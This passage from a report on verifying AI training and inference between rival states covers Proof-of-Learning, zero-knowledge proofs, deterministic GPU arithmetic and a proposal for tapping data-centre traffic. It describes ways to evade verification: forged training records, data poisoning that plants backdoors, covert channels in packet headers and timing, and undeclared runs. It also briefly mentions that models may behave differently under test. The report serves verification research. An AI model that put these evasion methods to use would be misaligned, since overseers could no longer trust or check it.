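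B needs a tolerance because GPUs can give slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation. Jia and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, using a scale on which 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating all 78,000 steps with the same starting weights and data order gave an error of 0.955, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. B therefore has to check short segments, with a tolerance larger than the error expected from an honest training run but much smaller than the distance between independently trained models.

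### How many segments to check

Suppose that a fraction *f* of the segments is false, and that B checks *k* segments at random. If repeating a false segment always exposes it, then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1 per cent of the segments are false, 300 checks give:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

The result hardly depends on the total number of segments. Checking 300 segments means repeating 3 per cent of the training in a run with 10,000 segments, but only 0.03 per cent in a run with a million. Shorter segments need more checkpoints, however, and so more storage. A million checkpoints of the 200-gigabyte model would fill 200 petabytes, and the developer would also have to save the optimiser's state, the running averages that help set the size of each update. With a common optimiser, these take up twice as much space as the weights.

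Random checks are much worse at catching a small falsification, as these figures for a run with a million segments show:

| False segments | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 950,000 |

The last row matters because a developer could fit the 250 or so poisoned documents that can plant a backdoor into one segment.

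These figures also assume that B never mistakes a false segment for an honest one. If the tolerance let half the false segments through, 300 checks would catch a 1 per cent falsification only 78 per cent of the time.

Jia and colleagues proposed checking the segments where the weights changed most instead of choosing segments at random. They reasoned that honest training usually moves the weights in small steps, while a forged record is likely to contain jumps.

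### The attacks of 2022 and 2023

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computing as training the model. In 2022, another group published a forgery that took less computing. Fang, Jia and colleagues, several of whom had designed the original scheme, examined that forgery in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022, published at a security conference in 2023). They found that it worked only when the verifier used weak settings, but then produced forgeries that passed under a range of settings and took even less computing.

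A dishonest developer can hide changes within the tolerance that B has to allow for noise, and nobody understands this noise well enough to set the best tolerance. Checking only some segments is also a weakness, because a developer that knows how B chooses them can influence which ones B repeats. Choosing at random would prevent this, but B would then be likely to miss small falsifications.

Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version of Proof-of-Learning without a better theory of how training works. If repeating a segment gives a result far outside a well-chosen tolerance, that is still good evidence of a false record, but a record that passes may be a forgery.

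The original claim would also have been too weak for use between states. A thief gains little from a forgery that costs more than training a model honestly, but a government that wanted to hide its training data might pay for several training runs.

### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore sets the stricter goal of catching any developer that misstates its training data, even one willing to spend more than the original run cost. The developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints.

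To stop the developer from inventing data to fit a finished model, they tie the run's randomness to the dataset. If *H* is a hash function, *d₁* to *dₙ* are the training examples and *r* is a random number, the developer calculates:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

A public procedure turns this seed into the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one document would therefore change both completely. Setting the random numbers this way should also block the backdoor by Goldwasser and colleagues that depends on choosing them.

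The verifier then tests whether each checkpoint fits the data that supposedly produced it. For any training example:

memorization = average error on unseen text − error on the example

Memorization of an example tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on it, and then fades. The verifier can measure memorization without repeating any training. Testing 1 per cent of the examples in every segment and checking the seed takes about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original run, not including any repeats of suspicious segments.

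Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. They also found the memorization pattern in published models with up to a billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger ones. They then simulated several kinds of false account:

| False account | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joining two separate runs into one record | The weights jumped at the join, and later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier data |
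| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | The invented checkpoints did not show the usual memorization pattern |
| Adding undeclared data to one segment | The weights changed unusually far, and repeating the segment gave a different result |
| Leaving out some of the declared data | Too few of the declared examples showed signs of memorization |

The additions that Choi and colleagues caught were fairly large, either 50 per cent more text of the same kind or 5 per cent more data consisting of computer code. The memorization test cannot find such additions, because the verifier does not know which examples to test. The researchers acknowledge that their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and so cannot yet detect a planted backdoor. A developer could also make small direct changes to the weights without being detected.

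The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. The data from those attempts does not exist when training begins, so the developer cannot hash it in advance. This is a serious gap, because reinforcement learning is now an important part of training leading models.

### Why the same code gives different numbers

A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each calculation, so the order of an addition can change the answer. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504:

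(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

The sum in the second set of brackets is −65,503. The format cannot represent this number, so the computer rounds it to −65,504.

A GPU divides long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPUs divide them differently. In another example from Badash and colleagues, multiplying two lists of four numbers gives 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so small differences can grow over a run.

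Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Some treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero. Different chips may also generate different random numbers from the same seed. Standard training software has a "deterministic" mode, but it only makes results repeatable on the same kind of machine.

### Getting an exact match

If B could reproduce A's numbers exactly, it would not need a tolerance, and a forger could not disguise changes as noise. B could also compare short hashes instead of whole checkpoints.

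Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU by recording how the original machine rounded. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's results to 32 bits, which usually removes the differences between chips. Occasionally a result is so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one chip rounds up and another rounds down. The trainer logs which way it rounded in these cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

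The main drawback is the size of the log. For a small version of GPT-2, it took up 18 megabytes for every step of 512 tokens, or about 35 kilobytes per token. If the log grew in proportion to the text, training the same model on 400 billion tokens would produce about 14 petabytes. The auditor needed fewer than one in ten million of the entries, but nobody yet knows how to predict which ones will be needed.

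*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the log by making every chip add numbers in the same order. Its software still calculates many sums in parallel, but adds the terms of each sum one after another. Training a Llama model with a billion parameters this way took 67 per cent longer on an A100 and 374 per cent longer on the older T4. This version worked only on a single GPU.

Most of the same team, at the company Gensyn, have since extended the method to a cluster. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s. Anyone can repeat any of the 80,957 training steps on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get exactly the same numbers. Gensyn published all the data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

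Badash and colleagues instead leave the original training unchanged. They worked out how several generations of Nvidia chips round and add, then wrote software that imitates this arithmetic on an ordinary processor. The software reproduced every matrix multiplication they tested, but they have not used it to repeat a whole training run.

| Work | Largest test | Cost to the trainer |
|---|---|---|
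| Srivastava and colleagues | Fine-tuning a model with 117 million parameters | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, plus the log |
| Arun and colleagues | Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on one GPU | About 2.3 times the training time |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Training a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 GPUs | About 5 times the training time |
| Badash and colleagues | Single matrix multiplications | Almost none |

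The fivefold slowdown excludes the time spent hashing the model's full state after every step, which Gensyn did in the actual run. With hashing, its software was nearly seven times slower than ordinary software, processing 169,000 tokens per second instead of 1.14 million. Gensyn expects to eliminate most of the slowdown from hashing. Even so, few developers of leading models would accept such a slowdown without a strong reason.

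### What exact repetition proves

Somebody would have to check every step for the method to guarantee, as Donaghy and colleagues say it does, that the model was trained exactly as declared. A typical step took the cluster 28 seconds, so a single H100 would need about 22 minutes to repeat it and nearly four years to repeat the whole run. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check individual steps. If 80,957 volunteers each chose a step at random, about 30,000 steps would still go unchecked, so someone would have to assign the steps, and also make sure that the volunteers were honest.

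Exact repetition also allows a referee to settle a dispute with little computation. Suppose B has repeated A's whole run and ended up with a different model. Arun and colleagues describe a procedure in which the referee asks both sides for hashes of their checkpoints at 20 points and finds the first interval in which they disagree. Both sides repeat that interval, and the referee compares another 20 points within it. For a run of 80,000 steps, four rounds are enough to find the first disputed step, since 20⁴ is 160,000. The referee then finds the first disputed operation within that step and repeats only that operation.

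A third country with little computing power could act as referee. Its verdict would be reliable as long as at least one side had done the calculation honestly. But B would first have to repeat the entire training run.

Even a full check would not show that the training data was harmless, since an auditor could easily overlook poisoned documents among the 332 million in Gensyn's dataset.

### What the verifier has to see

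To repeat a segment, B needs the segment's data, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints at both ends. Gensyn published all of this, but most developers treat it as secret. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier is trusted to protect whatever it receives, an assumption rival states could not make.

The developer can limit how much data it reveals by giving B only what it needs to check the chosen segments. If training uses each piece of data once, as is often roughly true for large language models, checking 1 per cent of the run reveals about 1 per cent of the data. With 200 passes through the same data, as in the ResNet-20 experiment, checking a random 1 per cent of each pass would reveal about 87 per cent of the data.

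Checkpoints are harder to protect, because a late one is almost as valuable as the finished model. Gensyn's model had an error of 2.59 on unseen text after 350 billion tokens and 2.58 after the full 400 billion. If A's developer wanted to keep its weights from B, it could not let B repeat a late segment on B's own computers. Protecting checkpoints matters less if the model's weights are published, but the data and code may still be secret.

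B may also need chips similar to the developer's if it checks results against a tolerance, and American export controls could prevent it from buying them. Gensyn's method avoids this problem because an ordinary processor can repeat the steps, though more slowly. But Gensyn describes its arithmetic library as proprietary, and a state would want to inspect it or write its own version before relying on the result.

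The two sides could instead repeat segments in a jointly guarded facility, or the developer could supply a zero-knowledge proof that keeps the data and weights hidden. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the need for computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also think Proof-of-Learning would probably require separate trusted clusters. They list detecting code and data designed to fool partial repetition as an unsolved research problem.

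### Runs that the record leaves out

A faithful record covers only the run that the developer declared. A's developer could let B check every step of one training run while secretly training another model elsewhere, and the record would not reveal it. This may not matter if B only wants to know where a particular model came from. But if A had promised not to train models above a certain size, B would also need evidence that A had no undeclared runs.

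One way to look for them is to account for all the time available on A's known chips. Suppose A declares a data centre with 10,000 chips. Over 90 days, they can provide:

10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours

If the declared runs used 20 million, A could have used the remaining 1.6 million for something else. Gensyn's entire run took only about 32,000.

Repeating a segment confirms what the chips calculated, but not how long they took. If a developer said that a run had occupied all its chips for 90 days, but faster software had finished it in 60, the chips would have been free for the other 30. To rule this out, B would have to know how fast the developer could have completed the run, and Baker and colleagues list estimating this speed as an open research problem.

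The calculation also leaves out any data centre that B does not know about. To find one, B would need other sources, such as its intelligence services or people willing to report what they had seen.

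## Kaizen and zero-knowledge proofs of training

If B checks a training run by repeating parts of it, B has to see some of A's data and checkpoints and can easily miss a small falsification. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems. A's developer does extra calculations to produce a short file, which B can check on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights or the data. Kaizen, a system from 2024, does this for a small image classifier. Nobody has done it for the full training of a large language model, because producing the proof takes far more computation than the training.

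### One training step as a set of equations

Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and predicts *y* by multiplying its input *x* by *w*. The weight is 3, and the only training example has *x* = 2 and *y* = 10. The model predicts 6, which is 4 too low. If the error is (*wx* − *y*)², the gradient is 2*x*(*wx* − *y*), or −16. With a learning rate of 1/8, the new weight *w′* is 3 + 16/8 = 5, and the model now predicts 10.

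The developer can write this step as four equations without fractions:

1. a = w × x (6 = 3 × 2)
2. e = a − y (−4 = 6 − 10)
3. g = 2 × e × x (−16 = 2 × −4 × 2)
4. 8 × (w − w′) = g (8 × (3 − 5) = −16)

The developer commits to all these numbers, then proves that they satisfy the equations. It uses commitments that anyone can add together to get a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers. Equations 2 and 4 contain only sums and multiplication by known constants, so B can check them directly on the commitments.

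Products of two hidden numbers take more work. To prove that *a* = *w* × *x*, the two sides can proceed as follows:

1. The developer picks two random numbers, *r* and *s*, and commits to them and to *b* = *ws* + *xr* and *c* = *rs*.
2. B picks a random number *t*.
3. The developer reveals *P* = *r* + *tw* and *Q* = *s* + *tx*, which B checks against the commitments.
4. B also checks, again using the commitments, that *P* × *Q* = *at*² + *bt* + *c*.

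If *r* is 4 and *s* is 5, then *b* is 23 and *c* is 20. If B picks *t* = 10, then *P* is 34 and *Q* is 25, and both sides of the last equation equal 850. If the developer had falsely committed to *a* = 7, the right-hand side would be 950. A cheating developer could choose *b* and *c* so that the check passed for one or two values of *t*, but would have to choose them before B picked *t* from an enormous range. *P* and *Q* reveal nothing about *w* and *x*, because *r* and *s* are random and all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

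Completeness means that B accepts whenever the statement is true and the developer follows the procedure. Soundness means that a developer with limited computing power has almost no chance of getting B to accept a false statement. Zero knowledge means that B learns nothing except that the statement is true. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds succinctness, which means that the proof's size and checking time grow more slowly than the computation it covers.

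The developer can also replace B's random number with a hash of the commitments. The proof then becomes a file that any country can check at any time, without contacting the developer.

### How Kaizen combines the steps

A step in training a real model involves millions of multiplications, most of them in long sums. Kaizen handles these with sumcheck, which checks a claimed sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds of questions and answers. A sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds.

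Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, then combine the proofs of the separate steps. Checking a proof is itself a calculation, so the developer can turn it into equations and prove that it was done correctly. After step 500, for example, the developer proves two things together:

- a valid proof exists for the first 499 steps;
- step 500 turns the model those steps produced into the model with this new commitment.

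Each new proof replaces the previous one, so the developer ends up with a single proof of the whole run, and its size does not depend on the number of training steps.

Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested Kaizen on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per training step. Proving a step took 22 minutes, though Liang and colleagues report about 15 minutes for the same model. The proof was 1.36 megabytes, and checking it took 103 milliseconds. Kaizen was 43 times faster than general-purpose methods for combining proofs and used at most 1/224 of the memory.

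Training for about three passes through a dataset of 50,000 images takes 10,000 steps. At 22 minutes per step, proving them would take 153 days.

In return, B gets a much stronger guarantee than from rerunning random segments. The proof covers every step, so a single false step in a million is as hard to hide as a false run. B also doesn't need to allow for rounding differences, have chips like A's or see the checkpoints.

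### Fixed-point arithmetic and non-linear functions

GPUs train models with floating-point numbers, which they round after each calculation. Most proof systems need whole numbers, so the developer has to use fixed-point arithmetic instead. It might store every value in hundredths, with 0.37 as 37 and 0.25 as 25. Their product is 925 ten-thousandths, which the developer has to round back to hundredths:

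925 = 9 × 100 + 25

The result is 9, with a remainder of 25. The developer also has to prove that the remainder is between 0 and 99, since otherwise it could claim a result of 8 with a remainder of 125. A proof therefore has to cover the rounding as well as the multiplication.

The numbers also must not wrap around the prime unnoticed. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that uses a prime of about 2.1 billion to prove a language model's answers. Adding up 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach about 500 million. Without limits on every intermediate result, a dishonest developer could use the wrap-around to pass off a wrong answer as correct.

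Non-linear functions also add to the computation a proof requires. One of the simplest replaces negative numbers with zero, but a number modulo a prime has no sign, so the developer needs extra equations to establish whether it stands for a negative number. The exponentials in a language model's attention mechanism are harder still. Many systems therefore use a table that lists every permitted input with its output, and prove that each pair in the calculation appears in the table. Solberg counts about 700 billion of these lookups for a 32-billion-parameter model reading 16,384 tokens.

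Proving a large matrix multiplication takes relatively little computation, because checking a product is easier than calculating it. Multiplying a 2,048 × 8,192 matrix by an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix takes 137 billion multiplications. With the method in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), the number of equations grows with the size of the two matrices, which together contain only 84 million numbers.

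The prover also has to account for every intermediate result. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The computation fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time. In the several systems they measured, no single operation always took the most time, so a chip that accelerated only one operation might not help much.

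### What it might cost to prove a frontier run

Kaizen's figures allow a rough estimate for a leading model, under these assumptions:

- The run takes 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024. Newer models may need more.
- Kaizen's classifier works on images 32 pixels square, each of which takes about 300 million operations to classify.
- Training on an image takes three times as many operations as classifying it, so a step with 16 images takes about 15 billion.
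- Proving time grows in proportion to the number of operations, and a language model's operations cost as much to prove as an image classifier's.
- The developer uses the same hardware and software as in the Kaizen test, and can divide the work among many machines without losing any speed.

The proving time would then be:

(3.8 × 10²⁵) / (1.5 × 10¹⁰) × 22 minutes ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁶ minutes ≈ 10¹¹ years

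That is 100 billion years on one machine, or 100,000 years on a million machines. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and even the order of magnitude depends on the method, since scaling by the number of parameters and training examples instead of by operations gives a figure about 15 times higher.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that Baker and colleagues estimated proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. The paper gives a training cost of around $100 million for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, so a proof would cost about $50 trillion.

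### The largest proofs of training

The largest models in training proofs have up to 13 billion parameters, but these proofs cover only a limited kind of fine-tuning, in which the developer leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains small additional grids of numbers. VeriLoRA, a system published in 2026, proves one step of this fine-tuning, including the gradient calculation and the update. Xia and colleagues report that the proof takes 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If full training had the same overhead, proving a $100 million run would cost about $100 billion.

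When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA themselves, checking a proof took 14 to 31 per cent as long as producing it. A receiving state would therefore need far more computing power to check thousands of separate VeriLoRA proofs than one Kaizen proof. Another system, VFT, can fold its fine-tuning proofs into one certificate. It takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, and checking takes less than 0.2 seconds, but the review gives no model size for these results.

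Proofs that cover the training of all a model's weights are still limited to much smaller models, with tens of millions of parameters at most. One system, VeriDP, proves that a developer limited how much each training example could change the model and added random noise, a procedure meant to protect the privacy of people in the training data. The largest model VeriDP was tested on had 11.2 million parameters.

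Liang and colleagues' method could show that a finished model performs as promised, but not how its developer trained it. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the developer cannot train the model on them first. For a 13-billion-parameter model, it took 131 seconds to prove the main operations, though this was not a complete proof.

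Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only a sample of the calculations in a large run. During training, the developer would publish hashes of intermediate results. An auditor would later pick entries at random, and the developer would prove that they were correct without revealing the model's design. The proof would cover the GPU's actual floating-point calculations. If 1 per cent of the entries were false, checking 4,605 would almost certainly find a false one. The researchers estimate that the changes to training would add about 2 to 10 per cent to its cost, and that a proof of concept could be ready in about three years.

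The saving has the same drawback as repeating random segments. If only one entry in a million were false, an auditor making 4,605 checks would miss the false entries more than 99 per cent of the time. The auditor would also need trustworthy equipment to record the traffic between A's servers. The design belongs in the "designed only" category and does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixtures of experts.

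Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving the gradient calculation for a model with at least a million parameters, which they say nobody has done. This is hard to reconcile with Kaizen's proof for a model with 10 million parameters, unless they mean a proof of floating-point calculations.

### Proofs of a model's answers

Inference, the use of a finished model to produce answers, is much easier to prove than training. The developer has to prove only the calculation behind an answer, not the gradients or the thousands of successive updates in a training run. It can also commit to the weights once and reuse that commitment.

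| System | Largest model | Speed on one GPU | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens in under 15 minutes | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion parameters | About 111 tokens per second | Yes |

Anthropic and researchers at several other institutions developed FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference, and announced it in November 2026. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

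Proofs like these could let B check which model it is using under remote access, where it has no file to hash. A's developer would publish a cryptographic commitment to the model B tested, then prove that later answers came from the same model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development.

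FlashProve's default proof confirms only one token, the next token to which the model assigns the highest probability. An optional check covers every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard. FlashProve does not check the random choices models often make between likely tokens, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as complete. Solberg, who developed the competing Sable system, points out these limits.

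A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stops. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs about 6 cents for a 4,096-token request. However, each proof reveals a little about the weights, and someone with about 20,000 proofs could reconstruct a secret model. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. Its proofs are also large, at about 135 mebibytes for 4,096 tokens.

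Both systems prove that answers came from a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the same next token as the original 86 per cent of the time. On a standard knowledge test, the whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals. FlashProve's version differed from the original on 6.8 per cent of tokens in one set of text and 9.4 per cent in another. If B had tested the original model, it would need to repeat at least some of its tests on the version covered by the proofs.

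If proving a training run ever came to cost 50 to 100 times as much as the run itself, the proof for a $100 million run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. A government might pay that once, but a developer would be unlikely to pay it for every model.

### Dong Ting's claim that cryptography can already do this

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that rivals should build means of verification without waiting until they trust each other. Cryptography "can already prove to an outside party that something happened" without revealing a model's weights or data, writes Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Whether this is true depends on what the developer wants to prove:

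| Fact to prove | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|
| The developer had already fixed the model when it published the commitment | A model of any size |
| The committed model would choose a particular next token | 400.7 billion parameters |
| The committed model gets a certain result on an auditor's texts | 13 billion parameters, main operations only |
| A fine-tuning step followed the declared procedure | 13 billion parameters, with the original weights unchanged |
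| Every step of a full training run followed the declared procedure | About 10 million parameters |

Dong's claim therefore holds for verifying which model produced an answer, at least for open models of the size that states might share. The evidence falls far short of supporting the claim for training history, because Llama 3.1 405B has about 40,000 times as many parameters as the classifier in the Kaizen test.

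Dong also suggests that AI systems could keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. A proof of inference can show that a committed model chose an action, but not what happened when another program carried it out. To check that, B would need a trustworthy log from the other program. Dong acknowledges that verifiable safety is at an early stage and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

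### What a valid proof leaves open

B can accept a zero-knowledge proof without trusting a chip manufacturer's keys, but it must rely on mathematical assumptions and the software that checks the proof. The checking procedure can be public, so B can write its own checking software. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that their protocol is sound and hides the weights, but they only tested the programs that implement it. An error in the checking program could lead B to accept a false proof, while an error in the proving program could leak A's secrets.

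Like a repeated run, a proof of training ties a model to the committed data but does not show that the data were free of poisoned documents. ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, lets an auditor request further calculations on the committed data after training. The auditor could ask how many documents contained a backdoor's trigger, but would first need to discover what the trigger was.

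As with Proof-of-Learning, B needs evidence that the starting weights were random. Otherwise, the developer could start from a model with a backdoor and prove a short, correct training run. B also needs to confirm that the model it received matches the final commitment, because the developer could have changed the model after the last proved step.

The proof also does not rule out other runs. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, each proof would update a running total of the operations used, so a developer could show that a run had stayed below a legal limit. This would stop A from understating the size of a declared run, but B would still have to look for undeclared runs by other means.

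## A proposal for monitoring data centres between rival states

To look for undeclared runs on B's chips, A has to monitor the machines, but B will want to keep its secrets. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a way to allow both. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers want an international agreement to halt dangerous advances in AI. The proposal is a working draft, published partly so that specialists would point out its mistakes.

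The draft assumes that A and B are rival powers with highly capable hackers. B might secretly break the agreement, and A might use the monitoring equipment to steal B's weights or customer data. In a real agreement, B would also monitor A's data centres. Cankaya wants equipment that both sides could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, at less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1 per cent.

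### How a record becomes a verdict

Suppose a user sends a request to a model in B's data centre. The AI servers there have no connection to the outside world except through monitored optical fibres. The check then works like this:

1. A network tap, a device that A supplies, copies the traffic on the fibre. The request and the answer pass through it as part of one long stream of data.
2. The tap hashes the stream in small pieces and sends only the hashes to A.
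3. B sees an exact copy of what the tap sends out. B calculates the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, to confirm that the tap is not leaking anything else.
4. B stores the traffic, along with a list of what it says each part was, such as a model's answer to a customer.
5. Later, A chooses some of the hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed room in B's data centre.
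6. B supplies the traffic that matches those hashes, with the model and the settings it says it used.
7. At least three separate groups of computers, which A, B and a third party each supply, check the traffic against the hashes and run the request again.
8. If the computers agree, the room releases a verdict to both sides. When they find no problem, the verdict can consist of nothing but the hashes that A chose.

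B fails the check if it can't produce data that matches a hash. If the second run gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate, because B may have lied about the model or the settings, or there may have been a technical fault. If the computers' results differ from one another, nothing leaves the room. A could rig its computers to cause such a mismatch and would learn one bit each time, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

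As with Proof-of-Learning, a random sample is enough to expose widespread cheating. Cankaya assumes that B wants to avoid being caught, and so will not cheat if:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

B owns the AI chips, so A does not rely on anything the chips report about themselves. The tap records what enters and leaves the servers, and computers in the sealed room test whether B's account explains that traffic. Those computers may also contain untrustworthy AI chips. A would therefore use a much simpler device to give the request to the chips in the sealed room and compare their answer with B's. These chips never receive B's answer, so a sabotaged chip could not simply copy it.

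The tap needs similar precautions, because B could hide messages in ordinary traffic. Every packet of data has a header with some values that the sender can choose freely, and B could use them to smuggle out the results of a secret computation. B could also encode a message in the timing of packets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that overwrites these values and evens out the timing.

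The new values have to be unpredictable, since a hacker who could guess them might hijack a connection. A and B would generate them with a "coin flip" protocol. In a typical version, each side commits to a secret random number, then both reveal and combine their numbers, so neither can control the result.

The only parts both sides have to trust are simple optical ones. The splitter that copies the light can be two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. A modern chip is much harder to inspect. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage one by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding a circuit or altering the layout.

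### Nuclear warheads and the Trilateral Initiative

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. They can confirm that a container holds part of a warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement reveals secrets about the design. An information barrier is a device that analyses the measurement and shows the inspectors only whether the object passed. The host country has to trust that the device does not record these secrets, and the inspectors have to trust that the host has not rigged it to pass everything.

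In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, began working on such equipment together. Under their Trilateral Initiative, the two countries would submit material from nuclear weapons to permanent monitoring so that neither could use it in weapons again. According to *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001), most of the early technical work focused on checking objects with classified features, including intact warhead components. The three parties developed information barriers, methods for checking the type and mass of the material, and a model legal agreement.

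They never put the system into use. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the initiative, recalls that the work had made substantial progress at the main facilities in both countries. Elections then brought in new leaders, whose administrations decided to end the effort in 2002, "call it a success, and walk away". Shea had an interest in defending the technical work, but was well placed to know why it stopped. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement could still serve as a basis for new ones.

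Cankaya concludes from this history that rivals should avoid jointly trusted electronics wherever they can. Decades of work on warhead inspection have produced such electronics only for very simple tasks. One American system, CIVET, runs jointly developed software on simple hardware and gives a pass or fail result. Running a large language model is far more complicated than analysing a radiation measurement, so Cankaya wants several groups of computers to do the same work.

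### Which claims the record supports

If an approved model gives exactly the recorded answer to the recorded request, A has strong evidence that B used that model for inference, because an altered or unapproved model would usually give a different result. A state that lets another host its model could use the same check to show that the host was running the right version for the agreed purpose.

Secret training is harder to rule out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that taps on the outside connections stop B from getting the results out but do not directly prevent the computation. B could train a model, leave it on the servers and use it openly if the agreement collapsed. Cankaya therefore also suggests wiping the servers' memory and comparing the work B declared with the amount its chips could have done.

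Checking a declared training run takes more equipment. The chips in a training run exchange far more data with each other than passes through the outside connections, so the taps would have to either cover this internal traffic or surround the whole cluster. In the comments on the forum version of the draft, Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

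The draft also proposes looking for banned uses, such as fraud or help with biological weapons. AI systems in the sealed room would read the sampled requests and judge their purpose. An early demonstration by Hausenloy and Li used Anthropic's Claude to distinguish training from inference using signs such as power use and temperature, but judging a user's intentions is harder.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 answers a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. A day without a failed proof would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that less than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules. If B's data centres handled 17 billion requests a day, up to 4.8 million of them could still have broken the rules.

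If B made a million forbidden requests every day, it would have about an even chance of escaping detection on the first day but only a 4 per cent chance of escaping for five days. But a government that needed only a few hundred answers to plan a cyberattack would almost certainly go undetected.

B might also send information past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep such leaks below about a kilobit per second. At that rate, smuggling out the 200-gigabyte model would take:

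1.6 trillion bits / 1,000 bits per second ≈ 51 years

But a kilobit per second is more than ten million characters of text a day, so the limit would protect against the theft of a large model much better than against the secret use of one.

### Which parts exist

Many of the parts exist separately, but nobody has demonstrated the whole system. Measured by the four stages of maturity, they compare as follows:

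| Part | Best evidence so far | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Splitters and taps | The German stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and time its traffic | Deployed, for other purposes |
| Hashing the traffic | Server tests at 400 gigabits per second | Shown in the laboratory |
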